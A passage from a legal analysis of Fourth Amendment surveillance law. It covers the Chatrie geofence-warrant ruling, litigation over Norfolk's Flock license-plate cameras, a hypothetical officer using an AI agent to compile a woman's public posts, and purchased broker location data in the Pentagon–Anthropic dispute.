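At about 4:50 p.m. on 20 May 2019, a man at a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, handed a teller a note demanding $100,000. When she said she didn't have access to that much money, he pulled out a gun, forced the manager to open a safe and left on foot with $195,000. From witnesses and camera footage, the police learned only that he had come from the corner of a neighboring church, apparently talking on a cell phone.

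On 14 June, still without a suspect, police applied for a geofence warrant, which requires a company to hand over data on every device that was inside a chosen area during a set time. They directed it to Google and drew the area as a circle with a radius of 150 meters around the credit union. More than 500 million people had turned on Google's Location History, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes, even when the phone was not in use.

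The warrant followed a three-step procedure that Google had worked out with law enforcement. Google first gave the police the locations of 19 unnamed users whose phones were in the circle between 4:20 and 5:20. The police picked nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, from 3:50 to 5:50, including movements outside the circle. The police then picked three and asked for their names. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it. Like the Swiss team's agent, the police used locations to identify a person, but they did not have to work out the name because Google already had it.

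The method had spread quickly. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 of them in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

Chatrie asked the trial court to exclude the location data. The judge agreed that the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception, which lets prosecutors use evidence that officers gathered while reasonably relying on a defective warrant. Chatrie pleaded guilty and appealed, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). A divided panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighboring states, held that there was no search because Chatrie had voluntarily exposed the two hours of data to Google. The full court then split seven to seven on whether there was a search and affirmed his conviction in one sentence.

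The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had meanwhile gone much further in the opposite direction in *United States v. Smith*. Welty's *Recent Developments Concerning Geofence Warrants* explained that, under the court's reasoning, geofence warrants inherently lack probable cause, so judges may never issue them. Kerr (2024), in *The Fifth Circuit Shuts Down Geofence Warrants*, wrote that the ruling astonished him.

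### Twenty meters and 720 readings a day

Kagan treated the case as an easy extension of *Carpenter*. Location History placed Chatrie within about 20 meters, while the sectors in *Carpenter* covered up to four square miles. The largest of those sectors had roughly 8,200 times the area of a circle with a 20-meter radius, and the smallest had roughly 260 times the area. Location History can also estimate which floor of a building a phone is on, so it can distinguish a doctor's office from an apartment upstairs.

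Google also records location more often, an average of 720 times a day compared with 101 in *Carpenter*. At those rates, one day of Google's data contains slightly more readings than the 707 in the seven days of carrier records that the Court protected in 2018. The two hours in *Chatrie* would contain about 60.

She gave two more reasons to protect the data. First, the police can choose any place, such as a crime scene, a protest march or a private home, and look back to see who was there. Second, users treat Location History as a journal that they can edit and check to remember a restaurant, whereas hardly anyone knows that carrier records exist.

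The government replied that Chatrie had given the journal to Google. Unlike carrier records, Location History is optional, and only about a third of account holders had turned it on. Kagan answered that Google repeatedly prompts people to turn it on and warns Android users that their devices will not "work correctly" without it. Google doesn't tell them in the prompt how often or how precisely it will record them. She also pointed out that almost everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email, requires some opt-in, so on the government's theory they could lose protection for all of it.

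Her test for sharing was whether a person discloses information in the ordinary sense of "wanting a third party to see or use it". Joan did want people to read her complaint about the bus, so this part of the opinion doesn't help protect her posts. It applies much better to the locations that her phone's apps may pass to a data broker, because she never wanted the broker to have them.

### No minimum duration

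The government mainly argued that two hours is too short to reveal much. It said that one stop at a doctor's office does not show why the patient went. It cited *Knotts*, in which the Supreme Court held that following a car for hours with a beeper was not a search.

Kagan agreed with Sotomayor's opinion in *Jones* that even one trip can be revealing. Police with a geofence can also start by choosing a revealing place, such as a political rally, and see who was there. But her main reply, which did not depend on how much the data revealed, was that the Court had never treated the Fourth Amendment as applying only when an intrusion "goes too far". Aiming a thermal imager at a house is a search even if it detects nothing intimate, and the agents in *Katz* conducted a search even though they recorded only 18 minutes of calls.

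In a footnote, she asked how a time limit would work. If officers could get six hours of data without a warrant, could one request data from 6 a.m. to noon and then start again at 12:30? Could state and federal investigators each take six hours? Kerr had asked similar questions about the mosaic theory for years. Kerr (2026), *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, supported the government because Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History, but urged the Court not to rely on the short duration. The majority followed his advice about duration but rejected his conclusion.

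Kagan also noted that the officers had chosen their two hours from a database containing everything. She wrote that being able to pick the right hours with hindsight was more a convenience for the government than a limit on its power. She therefore judged the method by the data it let the police reach, and gave little weight to how much they took.

Before *Chatrie*, a prosecutor could have argued that *Carpenter* protected seven days of records, while an agent reading Joan's public traces can place her somewhere on only five days in March. After *Chatrie*, even one day is enough if the Fourth Amendment covers the agent's work at all. Kagan added that whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds". A court would therefore have to classify the detective's question about Joan's evenings as of the moment he asks it, whether the answer turns out to be one choir practice or three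 years of her life. The detective would then know beforehand whether he needs a warrant. Kerr had complained that police could not know this under the mosaic theory.

The difficulty is that the Fourth Amendment must cover the agent's work in the first place. Kagan wrote that where the amendment applies, it applies regardless of the quantity of information. A prosecutor could use that principle in reverse, arguing that if a detective who reads one public post has not conducted a search, neither has one who reads a thousand. The mosaic theory depends on quantity, which is irrelevant in this part of the opinion.

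Joan's lawyer would do better to compare the agent to Google's database. An agent can search years of posts about anyone, so the lawyer could argue that it doesn't matter how few facts it returns. The comparison is strained in Joan's case, because no website recorded her location every two minutes.

### "Confined to public roads"

Kagan gave two reasons why *Knotts* did not help the government. The first was that the Court had limited that decision to a rudimentary device and left more sophisticated surveillance for later. An AI agent is not rudimentary, so this reason favors Joan.

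The other reason favors the government. Kagan called it crucial to *Knotts* that the surveillance was "confined to public roads", whereas phone records also reveal movements indoors. The government had conceded that tracking someone into a private home for two hours would "probably" be a search, but said this should not concern the Court because Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that officers cannot know in advance which locations the data will reveal.

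In a footnote to this passage, Kagan answered an objection from Justice Alito, who dissented and had pointed out that this geofence centered on a credit union, a public place. She first answered that the warrant had set those boundaries. If obtaining the data were not a search, the police would not need a warrant, and nothing would confine them to the area around a bank. She then observed that the circle also included the church, and that Google had told the Court that geofences commonly cover homes, hotels and places of worship. Finally, the data from the second step extended beyond the circle and showed people traveling to private residences, a school and a hospital. She concluded that the boundaries did not turn Location History into a "public-movements-only technology".

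Kagan did not say how the Court would treat a technology that actually recorded only public movements. A prosecutor would argue that an AI agent that reads open websites is such a technology, since anyone can see every page it uses.

The example doesn't fit *Knotts* neatly, because the car in that case was in a public place, whereas in Joan's case only the record is public. Her friend's picture shows the inside of a church hall. To defend using it, the prosecutor would have to rely more on the statement in *Katz* about what a person knowingly exposes than on *Knotts*, and the friend posted the picture, not Joan. An agent can also draw conclusions about the inside of a home, such as that Joan's will be empty until 7 April. In *Karo*, government agents needed a warrant to find out what was in a house at a particular time, but they had used a hidden transmitter, whereas Joan herself announced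 from an airport that she was away.

Kagan recalled that five justices in *Jones* had considered long-term GPS tracking a search, even though the Jeep was on public streets. She did not hold that police may always track people in public without a warrant. TeachPrivacy (2026), the privacy scholar Daniel Solove's blog, lists as one of the ruling's points that surveillance in public does not by itself eliminate a reasonable expectation of privacy.

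Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, recognize that the remark about public roads could hurt people who challenge license plate readers, drones or face recognition, but they doubt that courts will make it the dividing line. They argue that it would be illogical to require a warrant for tracking people inside a church or an abortion clinic but let the government track everyone who walks in and out without one. This is a good objection to the policy but less secure as a prediction, because the Court drew a very similar line in *Knotts* and *Karo* together and has overruled neither.

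The passages can be reconciled, but in a way that gives Joan little comfort. Phone records may be protected from the first minute because they can track a person indoors, while tracking that covers only public places may become a search when it captures something like the whole of a person's movements. Duration would then still matter for public data, and judges would still have to answer Kerr's questions about it.

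### Gorsuch and the diary as property

Justice Gorsuch supplied the sixth vote but would abandon the *Katz* test. He asked why tracking Chatrie digitally for an hour or two invades a reasonable expectation of privacy when an officer could have tailed him for just as long without conducting a search. The majority has to answer by pointing to what else digital tracking can reach, because both methods could reveal the same movements over those two hours.

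Gorsuch preferred to start from the text of the Fourth Amendment, which protects people's "effects". He wrote that the word covered most kinds of personal property when the states adopted the amendment. He counted the Location History as Chatrie's property because the agreement with Google called it "your" information, and Chatrie could review, edit, export or delete it. Google had also promised to protect it from unauthorized access, and Virginia law treats computer data as property. In his view, Chatrie still owned the records even though Google stored them and could use them for some purposes, just as a driver still owns a car he leaves with a valet. On this view, the government searched Chatrie's effects when it made Google go through his data, and again when officers examined the results.

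The theory has the advantage that phone users' protection would not shrink as they became used to surveillance, but it depends on what a contract or state statute happens to provide. TeachPrivacy questions whether people have the property rights that Gorsuch assumes, and Kerr's brief argued that Chatrie probably lacked enough control over the records. Supporters of the theory think the majority drew on the same idea without admitting it. Law & Liberty's *Chatrie and the Long and Winding Road to Privacy* complains that Kagan freely called the records Chatrie's own but would not let ownership decide the case.

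Gorsuch's property-based reasoning would do little for someone whose traces are public. Joan may own the text of her post about the bus, but she has invited everyone to read it. The running club compiled the race results, and her friend took the choir pictures. His reasoning would protect a diary of her movements kept in her own account, but probably not the same diary if a detective's AI agent compiled it from other people's pages.

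### Alito and Barrett in dissent

Alito argued that no earlier understanding of the Fourth Amendment supported Chatrie. He imagined a man who lets a travel agency keep a detailed record of his road trips in return for advice. For the first century of American history, the man could not have objected to a grand jury subpoena for the agency's records, because an order to produce documents was not a search. Alito also denied that Chatrie owned what the police had learned. Google had given them a spreadsheet of historical facts, and in Alito's view a person doesn't own the fact that he was at a credit union at a certain time. Alito reasoned that if Chatrie had written a private memoir of his crimes, he could not have stopped the police from asking the proofreader about it.

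Alito thought the third-party doctrine decided the rest. Like the bank in *Miller*, Google was a party to a business relationship. It used the locations to sell advertising and told users that it might share them with law enforcement. *Carpenter* had made an exception for comprehensive records that covered a long period and that people could not avoid creating, and he found none of these features here. The request covered two hours, centered on a public place and concerned a service that most account holders do without. If the data showed somebody in a private place, a judge could exclude that part, as the Court had done in *Karo*.

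Kagan's point that only the warrant had kept the request small answers much of this well. Alito replied that police would still need a warrant for a week or more of sensitive data that people cannot avoid creating. But that would let them make shorter requests without one, and he did not say how many they could make about the same person.

He was more persuasive about the majority's distinction. He repeated Justice Kennedy's comparison with bank records, which police can still get without a warrant, and asked what would now happen to Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments. In a footnote, he raised location data from Apple Pay, which could count as either a payment record or a phone's location. Kagan did not answer. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment*, which welcomes the ruling, concedes that the Court has never fully explained why bank records and phone locations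 differ.

Only Justice Barrett joined Alito's argument that the Court's precedents favored the government. Justice Thomas joined only the part in which Alito said the Court should not have decided the case. Barrett also wrote a short dissent. She did not dispute *Carpenter*, but thought Chatrie could not reasonably expect privacy in "data about his public movements that he voluntarily disclosed to Google".

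Barrett's description fits Joan's post better than Chatrie's records. Joan told everyone about a bus stop, whereas Chatrie disclosed his movements to one company, through a feature that would also have recorded him at home. The majority rejected Barrett's conclusion about Google, but it did not have to consider information that someone deliberately publishes. A judge could therefore follow *Chatrie* and still rule that a detective may read Joan's posts without a warrant.

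### Beyond Google's database

In July 2025, before the Court ruled, Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer respond to this kind of geofence warrant. Alito called the procedure obsolete and thought this was reason enough not to decide the case. Police have also served geofence warrants on Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber, but Google was the only company known to respond.

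Many other companies still collect locations. NC Criminal Law cites Starbucks, which states in its privacy notice that it gathers precise locations and sets no specific limit on how long it keeps them. Police will now normally need a warrant to demand such data, though the Court left open an exception for emergencies.

Commentators disagree about how much the ruling changed. Just Security calls it narrow and incremental, while Alito predicted "seismic waves". In *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, Kerr found it surprising and expansive, and suggested that people may now have more constitutional privacy in what they do on their phones than in what they do at home. The holding covers only phone locations, but Kagan's reasoning could apply much more widely, because she compared the records with emails, photographs and calendars, and refused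 to decide app by app what is protected.

The next disputes may concern searches based on what people typed. In a reverse keyword search, police ask a company who looked up a certain term, such as a victim's address. *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, cites a 2023 Colorado decision that required a warrant for such a search and a 2025 Pennsylvania decision that did not. Laperruque and Ringrose expect the same question to arise about prompts typed into AI systems. For example, police might ask an AI company who had asked its chatbot about Joan.

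The ruling also concerns data that the government demands, and the Court did not discuss purchased data. Laperruque and Ringrose argue that payment should make no difference when a phone user never meant to share anything. According to Just Security, *Chatrie* gives no guidance on purchases. The law firm ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) points out that the decision restricts law enforcement and does not stop companies from collecting or selling location data.

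### The warrant goes back to the Fourth Circuit

The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid at each of its three steps. The warrant had to show probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search would turn up evidence of the crime, and describe the search specifically enough to prevent a general search.

Chatrie challenges even the first step, arguing that Google had to search the accounts of all 500 million users to find 19 phones. Just Security reports that he compared this to opening every safe deposit box in a bank because one may hold contraband. If judges accept that argument, hardly any search of a large database for an unknown suspect could be upheld. In his brief, Kerr defended the first step because it was narrow in time and area, but called the validity of the second unclear.

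Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third steps were unconstitutional. The warrant said only that officers would "attempt" to narrow the list, gave them no criteria for doing so, and let them ask for more data without returning to the magistrate. Officers first requested the additional movements and account details of all 19 users, and cut the list only because Google insisted. The data for three of the nine remaining users still showed trips to or from sensitive places. Jackson's objection is hard to answer, because Google, which has no duty to protect the public, did the narrowing that was the judge's job.

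The courts could set several different standards, and Laperruque and Ringrose describe a strict one and a looser one. The strict standard would require police to have probable cause to suspect everyone inside the fence, which would rule out most geofences. The looser one, which Justice Kavanaugh suggested at oral argument, would require only that everyone there was probably either a suspect or a witness. Police could then probably identify everyone at a protest where a crime took place.

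How much a warrant protects people also depends on how carefully judges read the application. TeachPrivacy quotes research in which judges eventually approved 98 percent of the warrant applications they reviewed and spent a median of three minutes on each review.

Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reports that a former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have asked the Fourth Circuit to find the warrant too broad. The court had not yet ruled on 20 October, when Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) reported that it had scheduled argument.

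Chatrie may gain nothing even if the warrant is found invalid. The Supreme Court declined to review the good-faith exception, and Kagan left the Fourth Circuit free to reconsider it. Alito put Chatrie's chances of excluding the evidence at "virtually zero", because the officers had gone to a magistrate when no court had told them what such a warrant required. NC Criminal Law also predicts that the exception will apply. Timothy Carpenter won his case in the Supreme Court in 2018 but then lost because of the same exception.

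## Norfolk's license plate cameras and the aggregation of public sightings

*Chatrie* left open how the Fourth Amendment applies to a technology that records only public movements. A lawsuit over license plate readers in Norfolk, Virginia, raises that question and is now before the Fourth Circuit, which is also reconsidering the *Chatrie* warrant. The cameras photograph cars on public roads, where any bystander could see them, and the police take nothing from anyone's phone. If the program is a search, it must be because of what the combined sightings reveal.

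### What the cameras record

The Norfolk Police Department rents its cameras from Flock Safety, which says it has plate readers in more than 5,000 communities. The department ordered 172 cameras in January 2023, at $2,500 each per year, and later added four, for a total of 176. Soyfer and Frommer (2026), who represent the two drivers suing the city, count 175 in *Opening Brief of Appellants* because one of the added cameras is not active.

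The cameras photograph about 97 percent of passing cars. Each record includes the car's plate number, make, color and features such as roof racks and bumper stickers, so an officer can search for a car without knowing its full plate number. Between 30 March and 27 April 2025, the cameras counted 41 million passing vehicles, or about 1.4 million a day.

Norfolk kept these records for 30 days until July 2025, when it shortened the period to 21 days to comply with a new Virginia statute. The city does not think the limit covers downloads, so an officer who downloads the data every few weeks can build a longer history. Officers must now enter a case or call number and a reason for each search, but they do not need a warrant or a supervisor's approval. Nobody in the department looked at the search logs until May 2025, by which time officers had run more than 230,000 searches. One officer had repeatedly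 given "la la la la" as the reason, and another "protestor identification".

The drivers are Lee Schmidt, a Navy veteran, and Crystal Arrington, a healthcare worker who often drives clients to appointments. From mid-February to early July 2025, Norfolk's cameras photographed his car at least 475 times and hers at least 324 times. Adding other Flock cameras in the region raises the totals to 526 for Schmidt and 849 for Arrington.

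### "The whole, or nearly the whole"

On 27 January 2026, Judge Mark Davis ruled for the city in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026). He found that the drivers had standing to challenge the collection and storage of their data, even though no officer had searched for their plates. But he held that the city's use of the cameras was not a search. *Carpenter* protects the whole of a person's physical movements, and Davis concluded that surveillance becomes a search only when it catalogs "the whole, or nearly the whole" of them. Norfolk's cameras are fixed in place and photograph a given car only occasionally.

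Davis relied heavily on calculations by Valentin Estevez, a labor economist hired by the city. Within the 21-day storage period, the cameras recorded Schmidt an average of 3.2 times a day and Arrington 2.1 times, compared with 101 readings a day in *Carpenter*. Sightings were 45 to 50 minutes apart on average.

Davis ruled only on the network as it stood and accepted that the answer could change as such systems become more intrusive. This reservation is sensible but makes the rule hard to apply. A police chief cannot tell which additional camera would make the network unconstitutional, and that may depend on cameras the city doesn't own. Estevez's averages left out those cameras, but they matter a great deal for Arrington, whose regional total works out to about six sightings a day.

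### Aircraft over Baltimore and cameras on a pole

The Fourth Circuit had already considered citywide aerial surveillance in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). Aircraft photographed about 90 percent of Baltimore during the day. People and cars appeared only as blurred dots, and the aircraft could not track them at night, indoors or in bad weather. An analyst needed hours to reconstruct a couple of hours of one person's movements.

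By eight votes to seven, the full court held that accessing this data was a search. It distinguished short-term tracking, which police could do before the digital age, from prolonged tracking that reveals "intimate details through habits and patterns". Gaps in the data did not change the result, because most people start and end the day at home, so an analyst could often pick up the same person's trail the next morning. Police could also fill gaps with other information, including from plate readers.

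The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, reached a different result that year in *United States v. Tuggle*. Investigators had used three cameras on utility poles to record the area around a suspected drug dealer's home for about 18 months without a warrant. The court held that this was not a search. The cameras showed who came and went at one address, but not where Tuggle went after he left. The judges were uneasy about the length of the surveillance, but did not think precedent allowed them to set a limit.

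*Tuggle* involved constant recording of one place, while Norfolk records many places intermittently. Neither comes close to meeting Davis's test of cataloging nearly all of a person's movements. The Baltimore test is whether surveillance reveals a person's habits, and 18 months of recording outside somebody's home would reveal many of them. The supreme courts of Colorado and South Dakota used similar reasoning when they held that police need a warrant to aim a camera at a home for months. Reason (2025) quotes a lawyer's summary of the two decisions, that people reasonably expect routines, such as when they are usually home, to stay private.

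### The appeal

In the Fourth Circuit (No. 26-1227), the drivers mainly argue that Davis applied the wrong test. Soyfer and Frommer say he should have asked three questions drawn from *Carpenter* and the Baltimore case: whether the cameras can reveal habits, whether they are much cheaper than human surveillance, and whether they let police look into the past.

On the first question, they rely on a simulation by mathematician Chad Higdon-Topaz. He generated more than 15,000 realistic car trips within Norfolk and checked them against the camera locations. About 79 percent of the trips passed at least one camera. In 55 percent, police could infer part of the route from the first and last sightings. For a person who regularly makes six different trips, he estimated a 99.4 percent chance that police could reconstruct at least one.

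A rough calculation shows why that figure is so high. If each trip has a 55 percent chance of being reconstructible and the chances are independent, the probability that none of the six is reconstructible is:

0.45⁶ ≈ 0.008, or 0.8 percent

However, a person's trips are not independent. Most start or end at home, and if there are no cameras nearby, police may miss part of each of those trips. The simulation also shows only what the network could record, not what it recorded about the two drivers.

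They turned to Andrew Wheeler, a crime analyst, to examine the drivers' actual records. On one day, cameras photographed Arrington's car 14 times. One sighting showed her heading toward her father's neighborhood, and another showed her leaving it about an hour later. Wheeler inferred that she had visited him and roughly how long she stayed. He acknowledged that such inferences were not certain, and Estevez called them speculative.

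Soyfer and Frommer also object that the average gap includes time when the car was parked. They imagine a commuter whom cameras record twice on the way to work, 15 minutes apart, and twice on the way home, with eight and a half hours in between:

- counting the whole day: (0.25 + 8.5 + 0.25) ÷ 3 = 3 hours
- counting only time on the road: (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.25 hours

The second figure better describes how closely the cameras follow a moving car. But what people do after they get out can be more private than the route they took, and the cameras reveal much less about that than Google's data does. Two sightings may place Arrington in a neighborhood for an hour, but not in a particular building. The carrier records in *Carpenter* often located a stop no more precisely than the cameras do.

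The drivers compare the cameras' cost of $437,500 a year with the more than $32 million it would cost to have 525 officers watch the same spots around the clock. They also argue that the system keeps a record of everyone's past movements, collected before police suspect anyone. Separately, they make a historical argument that people in 1791 would have called any purposeful investigation a search, and would have considered a search directed at every driver as unreasonable as the general warrants they hated.

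The city's case rests on *Knotts* and on its cameras recording less of a trip than an officer following the car would see. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* likewise argues that Flock's alerts do not follow a car continuously. The city can distinguish its cameras from the Baltimore aircraft because the aircraft recorded nearly everywhere at once. A plate reader also identifies the car and not the driver, though the driver is usually the owner or a relative.

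The two sides also disagree about when a search would take place. Davis suggested that data nobody looks at reveals nothing. The drivers answer that, by that reasoning, the government could record every phone call and get a warrant only before listening. This is a powerful reply, but it supports a broader rule than the drivers need. No judge could issue a separate warrant for each of 1.4 million cars a day, so treating collection as the search would probably end the program in its present form. If the search is the officer's query, Norfolk could keep the cameras and require a warrant to look up somebody's history. *Karo*, which held that handing over an unmonitored beeper was not a search, favors treating the query as the search.

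### What *Chatrie* changes

WV MetroNews' *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?* (2026) points out that Davis ruled before the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*. That decision most weakens his reasoning about the quantity of data, because the Court treated obtaining two hours of location data as a search, even though two hours cannot cover nearly all of anyone's movements. Kagan also judged Google's database by what police could access through it, which supports the drivers' emphasis on what the cameras can do.

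But Norfolk's cameras, like the beeper in *Knotts*, reveal movements only on public roads. The city can therefore accept everything she wrote about phones and deny that any of it applies to a camera at an intersection. *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, a brief for the libertarian Cato Institute (Bondank-Harmon, Skorup and Cavedon, 2026), argues that the Court has since refined what it said in *Knotts* about movements from one place to another. The Court has done so, but more clearly for phones than for cars.

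The drivers avoid one difficulty that Chatrie faced. He had turned on Location History, whereas they gave Norfolk nothing voluntarily and the law requires them to display a plate. But Justice Gorsuch's property theory does little to help them, because they have no obvious claim to own photographs that the city's cameras took.

The appeal was still pending on 7 October 2026, when Smalley reported a contrary ruling in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (2026). A Tulsa County deputy saw a car with a California plate change lanes without signaling. He searched Flock's national database, found about 50 sightings of the car in several states over the past month, stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, and found methamphetamine. On 1 October, Judge Sara Hill excluded the evidence. She relied repeatedly on *Chatrie* and observed that cell phones also move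 through public places where people can see their owners.

Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama disagreed in November and refused to exclude plate reader evidence, according to Sanders (2026) in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*. Lewis said that the database provides snapshots and that a court may not speculate about Flock's future capabilities. He also noted that a driver must "actively pass by" a camera before it can record anything.

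The number of readings does not explain these results. The table uses the average rates for Carpenter, Chatrie and the Norfolk drivers.

| Whose records | Approximate readings | Period | Did the court find a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter's phone | 707 | 7 days | Yes |
| Chatrie's phone | 60 | 2 hours | Yes |
| Schmidt's car | 67 | 21 days | No |
| Arrington's car | 44 | 21 days | No |
| Kyle's car | 50 | About a month | Yes |

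The cameras recorded Kyle's car fewer times than Schmidt's, over a longer period. A deputy had looked Kyle up and used her history against her, whereas nobody had looked up Schmidt. The larger difference between the cases is how the judges described the technology. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor whom Smalley quotes, says Hill saw a tracking system where others see "just a fancy camera".

### Have more than 30 courts upheld plate readers?

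Supporters of the cameras claim that more than 30 courts have upheld them. They are right about the trend. Smalley reports that courts had consistently ruled for the police before Hill's ruling, and Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search," District Court Rules* (2026) reported another such ruling in September, after *Chatrie*. The exact number is harder to confirm, and it is of little use in assessing a network like Norfolk's.

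Many of the rulings concern a handful of pictures. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, a 2025 robbery case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, Judge Philip Calabrese reviewed the earlier decisions. According to FourthAmendment.com's *N.D.Ohio: ALPR does not equate with CSLI*, which reproduces part of his opinion, one case involved two images, another three locations, and a third about two dozen snapshots over ten weeks. Exceptions included a case with 106 results over four and a half months. A court that lets police look up three sightings of a suspect has not necessarily approved looking up a month of them, or storing everyone else's sightings. The Institute for Justice (2025), the law firm behind the Norfolk case, similarly argued to Davis that earlier rulings on evidence did not settle the drivers' claim.

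*Sturdivant* shows why simply counting rulings is misleading. Calabrese admitted the evidence, so the case counts as a win for the police. But he called the question "close and difficult" and warned that the amount of data went far beyond most earlier cases and could put such evidence at risk without a warrant. The case is now before the Sixth Circuit, where the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the ACLU filed a brief on 9 November (Crocker, 2026, *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*). Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, sees recent federal and state cases as a sign that the cameras are unconstitutional. Lewis ruled the other way two weeks later, so it is too early to call those cases a trend.

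### Three months of Joan's public posts

None of these courts had to consider an officer who uses an AI agent instead of a camera. Suppose an officer investigating thefts from dental practices asks an agent where Joan Tillery was between 1 March and 31 May. The officer has no warrant and no particular reason to suspect her. The agent reads only open pages and finds 31 dated items: 13 of her own posts, 15 photographs in which friends tagged her, and three race results. They show where she was at some point on 17 of the 92 days. In a summary, the agent also names the few streets where she probably lives, reports that she is out every Wednesday evening, and identifies a friend with whom she seems to spend most Sundays.

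The prosecutor would say this is not a search. Norfolk had to install cameras to observe Schmidt, while Joan and her friends created these records themselves and made them public. Lewis's remark about actively passing a camera applies even more strongly to someone who actively posts. Seventeen days out of 92 is also far from the whole of her movements. Joan did not take the tagged photographs, but a friend who saw her at choir practice is free to tell the police, and publishing a picture gives them the same information.

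That argument depends on every item being public. If the agent had used one photograph visible only to approved friends, the prosecutor could no longer say that Joan or her friend had shown it to everyone. The same would be true of a purchased file of phone locations. The officer would therefore need a record of which pages the agent opened and whether each was public at the time.

Joan's lawyer would start with the Baltimore case, in which the court considered what the data could reveal and did not excuse police because they had to infer the rest. The agent inferred that Joan is out every Wednesday and spends her Sundays with a particular friend, which no page states, much as Wheeler worked out Arrington's visit to her father. The agent can also look back much further than Norfolk's 21 days. Stolmack, in a law review comment on plate readers, calls vehicles a nearly inevitable fact of American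 life. Posting is easier to avoid than driving, but Joan can't easily stop her friends from tagging her or the running club from publishing results.

The lawyer's argument depends on the routine having emerged only when the agent combined the items. If Joan had written "choir every Wednesday, as always" in her profile, the agent would only have found a routine she had already stated, and the officer would have learned no more than any reader of that page. The argument is also weaker if the agent only returns 31 links in date order, though that list would still make the pattern easier to see.

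Under current law, the prosecutor would probably win. The Baltimore police made their own record of people who had published nothing, and Google's users had not made their locations public. Joan's lawyer would have to persuade a court to extend those cases to published material. A ruling for Norfolk on Davis's reasoning would make that almost impossible, because 17 days is not nearly the whole of three months. A ruling for the drivers based on habits and patterns would help Joan, but she would still have to explain why the police may not draw conclusions from what she and her friends chose to publish.

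Joan's case would be stronger if the officer also gave the agent three weeks of sightings from Norfolk's cameras. EPIC (2026), in its brief for the drivers, warns about police combining plate data with other information. A photograph of a Sunday lunch might explain why Joan's car crossed the city, and the sightings might show other Sundays when she made the trip but nobody took a picture. The prosecutor would want the court to assess the posts and the sightings separately, since each is easier to defend alone. But the officer would have given the agent both because each could fill gaps in the other.

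## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over analyzing purchased data on Americans

If Joan Tillery's posts and the city's cameras don't reveal enough about her movements, an officer may be able to buy more information. Federal agencies have for years bought phone location data from brokers without warrants, on the theory that a purchase is not a search. In early 2026, such data became part of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic filed two lawsuits, which have so far had opposite results.

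### From an app to an agency

Suppose Joan installs a weather app and lets it use her location. The app may contain another company's code, which collects the phone's coordinates and sends them on. If the app shows ads, it may also auction each ad space on her screen instantly. All the bidders, including those that lose, receive a description of the phone, often with its location and an advertising identifier, a code that distinguishes the device without naming its owner.

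Brokers gather these records, trade them with one another and sell access to the combined file. Venntel, a subsidiary of the broker Gravy Analytics, sold phone locations to government agencies, including the Internal Revenue Service and parts of the Department of Homeland Security.

On 3 December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair business practices, announced settlements with Gravy, Venntel and another broker, Mobilewalla. Gravy and Venntel claimed to process more than 17 billion signals from about a billion devices every day. That averages about 17 signals per device per day, far fewer than the phone records in *Carpenter* or *Chatrie* contained. Still, three weeks of data would include about 357 signals per device, which could easily show where a phone spends its nights and working hours.

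The FTC alleged that Gravy kept using location data after learning that people had not given informed consent, and that it sold conclusions about their health, politics and religion. The agency also accused Mobilewalla of keeping data from advertising auctions even when its bids lost. Between January 2018 and June 2020, Mobilewalla collected more than 500 million advertising identifiers paired with precise locations.

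The settlements became final in January 2025 and restrict the sale of data about visits to sensitive places, such as clinics and churches. But the order against Gravy and Venntel makes exceptions for national security and law enforcement, so it protects Joan better against advertisers than against the agencies that were Venntel's customers.

### The argument that buying is not searching

Government lawyers argue that an agency that buys location data from a willing seller, as an advertiser would, does not force anyone to hand it over. They add that phone owners agreed to share their locations when they accepted an app's terms, and that the data contains no names. Because the police in *Carpenter* had compelled phone carriers to produce records, the lawyers read that decision as not covering purchases.

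The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, told Senator Ron Wyden in a January 2021 memo that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant to buy or use commercial data for intelligence purposes. The agency kept locations of phones in the United States in a separate database, and its staff needed special permission to search it. They had received permission five times in two and a half years.

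However, the inspector general who oversees the Internal Revenue Service reviewed the agency's use of Venntel and warned in 2021 that courts might extend *Carpenter* to purchased location data.

The Pentagon's intelligence rules define publicly available information to include anything "available to the public by subscription or purchase". Under that definition, a broker's record of three weeks of Joan's movements counts as publicly available, just as her post about the late bus does.

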